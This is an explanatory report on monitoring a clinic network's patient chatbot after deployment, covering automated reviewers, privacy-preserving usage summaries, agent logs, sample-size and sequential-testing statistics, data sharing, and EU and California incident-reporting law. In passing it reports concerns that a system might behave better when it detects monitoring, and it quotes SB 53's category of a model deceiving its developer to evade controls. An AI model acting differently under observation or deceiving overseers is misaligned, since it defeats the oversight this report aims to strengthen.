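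The results are much worse for noticing what an answer leaves out, a task that matters to the clinics. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to find incomplete answers to patients' questions, using several scoring guides. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the models would have saved them almost no work.

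Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia.

The strongest model in the study was GPT-5 Mini, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer reviewer may do better. The comparison on the larger dataset is also indirect, because another language model produced the reference verdicts by applying the doctors' criteria. On the smaller dataset, where clinicians judged the answers themselves, the best score was only 0.56.

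The clinics could reasonably use a model for narrower questions, such as whether a patient mentioned chest pain or whether the advice included a time limit. They should compare its answers with doctors' answers on their own transcripts, correct their estimates for its errors, and repeat the comparison whenever the reviewing model or the chatbot changes. They should be especially cautious if both are built on the same model, because the reviewer may then miss the chatbot's mistakes.

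### Summaries that protect privacy

Reading transcripts exposes what patients said in confidence. A developer with many customers may have no right to read them, and may only want to know what people use the system for. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for finding this out from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

A model reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as what the user wanted. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and a model writes a short description of each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and totals.

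In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic. The Stanford team found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. A finding like this can show an evaluator that the description of the deployment context is wrong.

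To protect privacy, nobody can look at a conversation to check how the model classified it. The outside teams tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the model tends to find a problem whenever a question asks for one, so questions need a "nothing notable" option. It also warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

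The minimum cluster size can also hide rare but dangerous advice from the clinics. If the tool drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and the chatbot gives three patients a month dangerous advice about insulin pumps, those three conversations will be left out of the results or included in a larger group about diabetes. Summaries are good at revealing unexpected uses, such as patients asking for help with insurance forms, but they can't replace a doctor who reads a sample of transcripts under a duty of confidentiality.

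Researchers also disagree about how much privacy these tools provide. Anthropic reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that attackers can still extract medical details from such tools despite their layered safeguards. Anthropic considers these attacks possible but impractical. *Urania* (2025) explores a stricter approach, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Differential privacy works by adding randomness or leaving things out, so some detail is lost.

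### When the system is an agent

Suppose the clinics now let the chatbot act as an agent that books appointments and requests repeat prescriptions. One request may take ten steps across the patient's record, the pharmacy's system and the clinics' calendar. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time. The clinics should therefore count completed tasks as well as correct steps.

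A transcript is no longer enough, because the chatbot may tell a patient that she has an appointment on Tuesday when the calendar has no such entry, or book it correctly after opening another patient's record by mistake. To detect both failures, the clinics need to log every action, the permission it used and the system's response, and to check the final state. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to assemble such logs when the components run in different places, and that identifiers for tracking agents are not yet standardised. Giving each task a number that all three systems record would be a sensible start.

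Agents are also easier to monitor in one respect, because some outcomes of their work can be verified immediately. For example, software can check within seconds whether an appointment exists, although it is as hard as before to establish whether the patient needed it.

A monthly chart is too slow for a system that could send hundreds of wrong prescription requests overnight. The clinics need limits that apply while the agent is running, such as an hourly cap on requests and a pharmacist's approval for any change of dose. Rao and colleagues also report concerns that a system might behave better when it detects monitoring. Logs from the pharmacy and the calendar help because they record the agent's actions without relying on its own reports.

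### Cadence, scope and human checking

Rao and colleagues leave several choices open, including how often to monitor and whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to events. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the clinics, the right frequency depends on how quickly each failure causes harm. A broken nurse button needs an alarm within minutes, but calculating the miss rate monthly is probably adequate if severe errors go straight to the medical director. Events such as a model update, a new medical guideline or the closure of a nearby clinic should trigger extra checks.

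Attendees asked whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk or on the particular use, and when an AI feature in an ordinary product is too minor to monitor. One way to decide is to look at the stakes in the context description. The clinics might run all the checks described here on the chatbot's medical advice but only count complaints about its parking answers. They would have to revisit that decision if patients started asking the parking assistant about chest pain.

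It is hard to decide how much checking to automate, because human review is expensive and difficult to expand during a fast rollout. User feedback can't fill the gap, since one attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and patients often can't tell when they have been given wrong advice. A standard could require people to review a minimum random sample of conversations, including some that passed the automated review, to find the problems it missed.

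### When monitoring becomes a formality

An organisation can do all of this on paper and learn nothing. Workshop attendees mentioned two causes, Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect. Under Goodhart's law, a developer whose payment depends on the miss rate may make the chatbot send almost everyone to a nurse. The streetlight effect is the habit of looking at data that are easy to find, such as response times and star ratings.

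Other signs that monitoring isn't working appear in the records. An alarm that has gone off six times without a decision is useless, and so is an alarm level that managers raise after every breach. If the clinics can't name one change they made in the past year because of monitoring, either the chatbot is performing very well or nobody is using the results. Attendees also asked how far to trust an organisation's monitoring of its own compliance. That depends partly on who chooses the sample, because a supplier that picks the transcripts can show the doctors only those in which the chatbot did well.

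The clinics can also test the monitoring. They could take 20 transcripts of urgent cases, rewrite the chatbot's advice to be clearly wrong, and mix them into the month's sample without telling the doctors which ones they are. If the doctors catch only 12, they are probably overlooking real misses too.

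## How much field evidence is enough

Suppose the clinics' doctors read 500 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the chatbot told someone with an emergency to stay at home. The developer wants to announce that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Five hundred conversations are far too few to support that claim, and a short calculation shows by how much. Similar calculations exist for comparing two groups, correcting for an unreliable reviewer and checking the same figure every month. All of them rely on assumptions that often don't hold for field data.

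### Rare failures

If failures occur at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. To a close approximation,

upper bound = 3/*n*.

After 500 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. Showing that the rate is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations, or 60 months of testing at 500 a month. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean five failures a month across the network. Kalra and Paddock use the same arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* to conclude that test driving alone can't show that self-driving cars are safe.

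One failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the clinics would then need about 47,000 conversations in total. Requiring no failures is harsh, because a chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. It would be fairer to set the sample size and the number of failures allowed together, before anyone reads a transcript.

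The rule assumes that the doctors drew the conversations at random, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, that the failure rate stayed constant, and that the doctors would have noticed every failure. The rate is very unlikely to stay constant over 60 months, because the developer will probably replace the model several times. If the doctors catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.6*n*), and they need 50,000 conversations instead of 30,000. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated that reviewers recognised 65% of adverse events on average, with individuals ranging from 6% to 93%.

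The clinics could read fewer conversations by checking only urgent cases, because only urgent patients can suffer this failure. Urgent cases make up 2% of conversations, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations is the same as 1 in 200 urgent cases. Six hundred urgent cases without a failure would support the claim, and doctors using the automated screen find 200 a month. But the screen misses a tenth of urgent cases, and the worst failures may be among them. To check the conversations it doesn't flag, the clinics would still have to read tens of thousands.

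Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test that finds no harm should shift belief from a given harm rate towards half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 458 prompts with no harm shift the odds tenfold towards the lower one. If it is 0.1%, 520 such prompts barely shift them. Modest tests can therefore provide good evidence about common harms, but no practical number of ordinary prompts is enough for very rare ones.

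Kaur proposes using a test that better distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones. In an example with invented rates, the test flags an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single run that flags nothing then gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% harm rate. The clinics' tests, in which volunteers act out heart attacks, are closer to this kind of test than random transcripts are. But nobody knows the two rates for a real test of this kind, so the clinics can't yet calculate how many conversations 100 volunteers would replace.

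### Comparing two groups

Now suppose that 40% of patients who use the web form take the course of action that doctors would recommend, and the clinics hope the chatbot will raise this to 45%. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Here *n* is about 1,530. Detecting half the improvement would take about four times as many people.

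The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of one clinic share its nurses, opening hours and neighbourhood. If whole clinics get the chatbot or the web form, the evaluators have to multiply *n* by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the within-clinic correlation, a measure of how much more alike patients of the same clinic are than patients in general. With 50 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, and each group needs about 3,030 people.

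That means 61 clinics per group, and the network has only 20 in total. Recruiting more patients at each clinic won't solve the problem. With ten clinics in each group, the patients in a group can never provide more information than 10/0.02 = 500 independent people would, so the trial could reliably detect only improvements of about nine percentage points or more. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that the number of clusters usually matters more than their size. The network could recruit other networks or settle for a weaker claim. A staggered introduction needs a different formula, because it also compares each clinic with its own earlier results.

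The value of ρ matters as much as the number of clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) reports a median ρ of 0.0185 across 112 variables in 73 practices, so 0.02 is a reasonable first guess. But ρ was 0.288 for whether a patient had had a recent creatinine test, which depends heavily on the practice's habits. Whether patients act on advice may also depend on the clinic, such as how quickly its nurses answer. At ρ = 0.1, each group would need about 9,000 people. The clinics should estimate ρ from their own records before they promise a result.

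### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Sample sizes would matter less if a language model could review every conversation. Suppose one reads all 50,000 and flags the 2% in which it thinks the advice lacks a necessary warning. Its *sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of good conversations that it leaves alone. If *f* is the share flagged, the true failure rate is

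θ = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated reviewers. With a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | True failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 940 |
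| 99% | 1.3% | 630 |
| 98.5% | 0.6% | 320 |
| 98% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, false alarms account for all the flags. In the second row, about half of the 1,000 flags are false alarms, and about 130 real failures are not flagged.

The clinics learn the two error rates by having doctors check some conversations as well. If the doctors check *m*₀ good conversations and *m*₁ bad ones, and the model reads *N* in total, the 95% margin of error for θ is roughly

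1.96 × √[*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − θ)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With 500 good conversations and 100 bad ones, the estimate of 1.3% has a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, even though the model processed 50,000 transcripts. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the doctors should spend their time on good conversations. About 2,800 of them would reduce the margin to 0.5 points. Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments and a procedure for dividing the doctors' effort between good and bad conversations.

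The correction assumes that the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on the checked conversations as on the rest. If doctors look for bad conversations only among the flagged ones, they will measure a meaningless sensitivity of 100%, because they never see the bad conversations the reviewer missed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when the reviewer is barely better than guessing, because the denominator approaches zero. The reviewers that DeLucia and colleagues tested on incomplete answers were close to that point, and no formula would have made their results reliable.

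### Checking every month

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the clinics run twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and run each at about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes real deterioration harder to detect, and the clinics have to know in advance how many tests they will run. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value until it falls below 5% is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

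Sequential methods let the clinics check the data as often as they like. One of them, the *e-process*, works like a series of bets. The clinics start with a stake of 1 and bet that the miss rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. They multiply the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2 for every urgent case the chatbot missed, and by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, for every one it handled well. If the true rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake in a fair bet *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, so an alarm set at a stake of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely.

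In a month with 20 misses among 200 urgent cases, the stake rises from 1 to about 62 and the alarm goes off. With 16 misses a month, the stake rises to 3, then 10, then 31, and the alarm goes off in the third month.

This simple version is slow to detect a problem after good months, because they use up the stake. A month with ten misses reduces it to 0.035, and after six such months a doubled miss rate would take almost six more months to trigger the alarm. The clinics can avoid this by dividing the stake into twelve parts and starting a new bet with one part each month. The total is still a valid e-process, and it would detect the same doubling in the second month.

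The 5% guarantee depends on the data meeting the method's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a related monitor to decide when to adjust forecasting models for electricity, traffic and weather data. On artificial data that met the assumptions, it raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real data it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, when the guarantee would have allowed about seven. Successive values in the real data depended on one another, and the monitor's adjustments changed the data it was monitoring. In one case, the adjustments made a brief error about twelve times worse.

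The clinics' data could violate the assumption too. During a flu outbreak, the chatbot might miss the same symptom thirty times in a week. Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor, exactly as installed, on data in which nothing has changed, and publishing the number of alarms. The clinics could do this by replaying transcripts from a stable year. Another option is to design the monitor to ignore harmless changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does this for credit models by taking each month's number of defaults as given and testing only which loans default.

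### Samples that leave out the failures

The clinics' own records made a miss rate of 5% look like 2.4%, because badly advised patients were less likely to reach a clinician. In general, the observed rate is

θ*r*₁ / [θ*r*₁ + (1 − θ)*r*₀],

where *r*₁ is the share of badly advised patients who enter the sample and *r*₀ the share of well-advised ones. In that example, θ was 5%, *r*₁ was 40% and *r*₀ was 84%. With the 820 patients in those records, the usual 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 3.5% and excludes the truth.

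An honest report would first give the lowest and highest possible miss rates. Of the 1,000 patients, the doctors know about 820, of whom 20 got bad advice, and know nothing about the other 180. The miss rate is 2% if all 180 got good advice and 20% if all got bad advice. The clinics can narrow this range by phoning a random 60 of the 180. They should expect to find about ten who got bad advice. Since each patient phoned represents three of the 180, that adds about 30 cases to the known 20 and brings the estimate back to 5%. Each patient who doesn't answer the phone widens the range again.

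Complaints are a poorer basis for estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures leads to a complaint. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is. Complaints are still useful for learning that a failure exists.

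### Averages that hide a harmed group

The overall rate could rise from 40% to 45%, as hoped, while the rate among Spanish speakers falls from 40% to 27%. This would happen if the rate among English speakers, who make up nine tenths of patients, rose from 40% to 47%. A trial large enough to detect the average improvement may include too few Spanish speakers to show the harm.

The clinics have to calculate a sample size for each group that matters. For a margin of error *d* around a rate *p*, it is

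*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

If the chatbot misses about 14% of urgent cases in Spanish, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 185 urgent Spanish cases. A random sample of 200 urgent cases contains only about 20 in Spanish. Since only 100 urgent cases a month are in Spanish, the doctors would have to read all of them for nearly two months.

Testing many groups raises the same problem as repeated checks. With 20 independent groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if each test has a 5% false alarm rate. The clinics should name a few groups in advance and treat differences found in any others as leads to follow up with new data.

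Sometimes nobody knows in advance which group to check. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor look for failures, choosing each new case based on the last, and use an e-process to test whether any sufficiently large group falls below a set standard. In their experiments, this sometimes took as few as 20 cases. The method can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. Passing the audit is also less reassuring when the auditor is unskilled, because an unskilled auditor may never test the group that falls below the standard.

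### When acting on a prediction removes the outcome

A good warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose the chatbot sends 100 patients with signs of a spreading infection to a nurse, and 40 of them would have ended up in hospital without treatment. Antibiotics prevent three quarters of these admissions, so the records show only ten:

observed rate = untreated rate × (1 − share prevented) = 40% × 0.25 = 10%.

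An evaluator who counts admissions would conclude that the chatbot was wrong about 90 patients. A developer who retrained the model on these records might teach it that the symptoms are usually harmless, and the next version would send fewer people for treatment.

The clinics can't withhold antibiotics to see who becomes ill without them. They can have doctors judge the advice using only what was known at the time. They can also compare their admissions with those at clinics still waiting for the chatbot. Both methods need a record of who was treated and when.

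Human review can hide failures, just as the nurses' phone calls could during the rollout. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that earn more freedom after a run of approved actions. The operator learns how often the agent fails under review, but needs to know how often it would fail without review.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Each of these calculations adds choices that an evaluator could make after seeing the data. If a chatbot has no effect and an evaluator tests five independent outcome measures, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Medical researchers deal with this by registering their plans before a trial begins.

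*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the practice to AI. Its protocol has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Before collecting data, the evaluators submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They can keep it private or show it only to a reviewer. At the end they publish or file a report that explains every departure from the plan. For a year of monitoring, the clinics might register the following.

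| Decision | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Miss rate among urgent cases; a third doctor settles disputes |
| Sample | 200 urgent cases a month from flagged conversations, plus 470 random unflagged ones |
| Alarm | A total stake of 20 on a doubling from 5%, using flagged cases, with a new bet each month |
| Named group | Spanish speakers, with at least 185 urgent cases |
| Missing outcomes | Phone a random third; report the best and worst cases |

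If the chatbot does badly in March, the developer can't switch to counting a case as urgent only if both doctors say so. The clinics can still change the plan when an outbreak or a software fault makes it unworkable, as long as they disclose the change. Carro and colleagues accept such changes, and exploratory analysis, if readers can tell which decisions came first. The plan therefore has to be dated before the data come in. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, registered its protocol and lists its deviations, but it says the protocol was registered before the manuscript was posted, which is a weaker safeguard.

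No trial has tested whether PREP-Eval makes AI evaluations more accurate. Carro and colleagues argue from medicine and psychology, where registration tends to reduce false positives. They illustrate the protocol with six cases, five of which are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards. The cases show how easily someone could fill in the template without committing to much. For a customer-service agent, the success criterion is that the metrics should "reliably assess" whether the new design beats the alternatives, with no minimum difference or margin of error. The protocol's task list suggests setting acceptable interval widths, and a standard that cites PREP-Eval should require those numbers.

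Carro and colleagues consider the protocol a poor fit for very short deadlines and for routine evaluations with settled methods. They also say it applies less directly to studies of how well people perform with AI, which would include the comparison of the chatbot with the web form. For that trial, the clinics would do better to follow the registration rules for clinical trials.

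## Who records, shares and reports deployment data

The clinics may not be able to get all the records they need for their registered plan, because several organisations each hold part of the record of any one conversation, as an invented case illustrates.

A 72-year-old man hits his head on a cupboard door and writes to the chatbot. In his first message he mentions that he takes a blood thinner, which raises the risk of bleeding in the brain. After twenty messages about his headache, sleep and tablets, the chatbot advises him to rest at home. Two days later, an ambulance takes him to a hospital outside the network with a brain haemorrhage.

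The company that made the chatbot (the application maker) had built it on another company's model. To save money, the application maker had set the software to send the model only the latest twelve messages of a long conversation, so the model never received the sentence about the blood thinner.

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see | What it would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | His messages, the advice and the outcome | How the chatbot produced the advice | The chatbot ignored him |
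| Clinics | The full transcript and their own patient records | The text that reached the model; the hospital's records | The model overlooked a warning sign |
| Application maker | Its settings, and the text it sent if it kept a log | What happened to the patient | Nothing went wrong |
| Cloud host, which runs the model on its computers | The time, size and success of each request | Usually the content | The service worked |
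| Model developer | At most, the shortened conversation | The first message and the outcome | The advice suited a mild head injury |

Someone can find the fault only by comparing the clinics' transcript with the application maker's record of what it sent. They also need to hear from the hospital, or they would have no reason to pick this conversation out of 50,000.

The same division prevents any one party from evaluating the system alone. If the miss rate rises in April, the clinics can't tell whether the developer changed the model, the application maker changed its software or different patients started writing. A 2024 study quoted by Rao and colleagues found that developers depend on deployers to collect and pass on information about who uses their models, so the developer may not know that clinics use its model.

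### Why the records stay apart

Some of the obstacles protect patients. Pratt and Tanjaya, in a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Promises to business customers can also block sharing. A model developer that has promised not to store its customers' text won't have even the shortened conversation. Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy, because times and details in an incident report can identify someone. In a small town, many people would recognise a 72-year-old who left by ambulance on a particular Tuesday.

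Companies may also withhold data to protect themselves. The application maker may regard its instructions and settings as trade secrets. It also has reason to fear the log that would explain the error, because the patient's lawyer could use it. Workshop attendees told NIST that companies lack incentives to report incidents, and that some have reasons to withhold "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". A company that expects lawsuits may decide not to keep detailed logs.

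The logs that exist may be hard to combine. Suppose the website, the application and the cloud host each number their records differently, and each conversation produces twenty requests to the model. The network then generates a million requests a month, or about 23 a minute. An investigator who knows only the minute when the man wrote would have about two dozen requests that could match each message.

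The clinics have no record of some AI use. A nurse who doubts their chatbot's advice might paste the patient's message into another chatbot on her own phone. If that second opinion is good, the clinics will credit their own system with the result. One attendee described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

Openly downloadable models are harder for their developers to monitor, and attendees called them "impossible to retract". If the application maker ran such a model on its own servers, the model's developer couldn't see how it was used or withdraw a faulty version. The clinics might still be better off, because the application maker would hold every input and output, and nobody could change the model without the application maker knowing.

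Each party may also expect another to do the work. A practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the EU AI Act writes for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers dismiss the evidence they need as "the vendor's job".

NIST's survey doesn't measure how often any of these obstacles prevents an evaluation, or which matters most.

### Five ways to connect the records

The table compares five remedies by what each would have added in the case of the head injury.

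| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The application maker must hand over the text it sent within five days of a request | Legal work, and probably a higher price | A small buyer can't dictate terms to a large developer |
| Minimum log format | A shared number links the transcript, the request and the model version | Engineering work at every supplier, and security for the logs | It creates another store of medical secrets |
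| Access for vetted outsiders | A researcher compares both companies' records | Vetting, a secure system and staff to answer questions | The companies may choose who gets in and what they see |
| Aggregate publication | Monthly totals of conversations and known errors for each version | A few days of staff time a month | The publisher picks the figures, and rare errors disappear in them |
| Trusted intermediary | An independent body finds the same fault at other clinics | Permanent staff and funding | One leak would expose everyone, and firms may withhold their worst cases |

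Storing the logs would be cheap. At 100 kilobytes per conversation, a month's text would take up five gigabytes. Protecting the text would cost far more, so a standard should require as little of it as possible. The shared record could contain only a conversation number, the time, the versions of the model and software, the type of advice, the number of messages the patient wrote, and the number the model received. In this case, the record would have revealed the fault without disclosing any of the text, because the patient wrote twenty messages and the model received twelve. Investigators could then request the text from whoever already held it.

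A log format is of little use if suppliers can refuse to share the logs, so the clinics also need contract terms that require sharing. A standard would help because a small clinic network could cite it instead of negotiating each clause. A dominant model developer could still refuse the terms, but the application maker needs the clinics' business and holds the more useful record in this case.

Vetted outsiders can ask questions that no company would ask about itself. But the outside teams that studied Claude conversations through Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool saw only one developer's data, with no record of what happened to the users afterwards. An outsider studying the chatbot would need data from at least the application maker and the clinics. One workshop attendee said that an organisation can also take months to approve a study, even one that is exempt from the usual rules on human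 subjects.

The case for an intermediary is strongest when failures are rare. An error that occurs once in 600,000 conversations would turn up about once a year in this network and look like bad luck. If thirty similar networks pooled their reports, they would have about thirty cases a year and might notice that all of them involved long conversations. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others and removes identifying details before sharing them. An intermediary needs a sponsor and legal protections that a standards body can't provide, so a drafter should start with the log format and the contract terms.

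### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an AI *incident* if the development or use of an AI system causes actual harm, and a *hazard* if the harm is only potential. The bad advice would be an incident if it contributed to the man's haemorrhage. It would have been a hazard if a nurse had read the transcript and phoned him in time.

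The EU AI Act requires reports only of a *serious incident*, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

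The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets them. It treats a condition that requires hospital care as serious harm and lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. In one example of indirect harm, which is close to the clinics' case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Under this reading, the haemorrhage would count if proper advice would probably have prevented it.

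The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. If the man had never mentioned the blood thinner, the application maker might claim this exclusion. That argument would be weak, because Bean and colleagues showed that people often leave out important information, so a provider should expect such omissions.

The Act wouldn't require anyone to report most of the chatbot's errors. Suppose the chatbot misses 50 urgent cases in a month and two of those patients end up in hospital as a result. Only those two cases would have to be reported, but an evaluator could learn just as much about the fault from the other 48.

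Incident reports are also poor at revealing harm spread thinly across many people. The chatbot has a higher miss rate among Spanish speakers, but each miss may look like bad luck. The Commission's draft would require reports of fundamental-rights infringements only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, so someone would have to analyse the monitoring data to discover that there was anything to report.

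### Who reports in the European Union, and when

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. The provider here is normally the application maker. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it could be the clinics if they had the chatbot built and offered it under their own name.

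| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

These are outer limits, because the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The application maker could correct the twelve-message limit quickly, but it should first report the planned change and save a copy of the old version.

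When the provider and the deployer learn of an incident on different days, the reporting deadline depends on whose knowledge starts the time limit. Article 73 counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Commission's draft names only the provider where it lists the three limits, although it mentions both parties in a passage on critical infrastructure. If the man died and the clinics spent nine days discussing it among themselves before telling the application maker, the maker might have ten days left to report or only one. The clinics' contract should require them to call the maker on the day they learn of an incident.

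The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system, inform the provider and the authorities immediately of a serious incident, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they can't reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to them. The draft guidance sets this at 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The six-month minimum could be too short for the clinics, since hospital and death records may take months to arrive.

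If the chatbot is legally a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the haemorrhage falls under the reporting rules for medical devices. If one company had made both the model and the chatbot, the report might go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the separate reporting duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which have deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

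Article 72 requires continuous monitoring as well as incident reports. The European Commission's *Article 72* text requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must also write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. Deployers *may* supply the data, so a provider that wants the clinics' records needs a contract. The article doesn't set a sample size, a metric or a maximum error rate.

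### What changed in 2026

Under the original wording, as reproduced by Springlex, the Commission had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The AI Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers still have to write a plan, but they will have more freedom over its contents, so two clinic networks' plans may be harder to compare.

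It is less clear when the duties themselves apply. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include the deployer's duties in Article 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus doesn't postpone, so they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same interpretation for AI in some regulated products.

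However, Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. The Omnibus also favours this argument, because under it the Act will cover high-risk systems released before the rules apply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private clinic's chatbot that went into service in 2026 and never changed much might therefore remain outside both articles indefinitely. A buyer who wants monitoring and incident reports now should put them in the contract.

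### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers a much narrower set of events. As enacted in 2025, it applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

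The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

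A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

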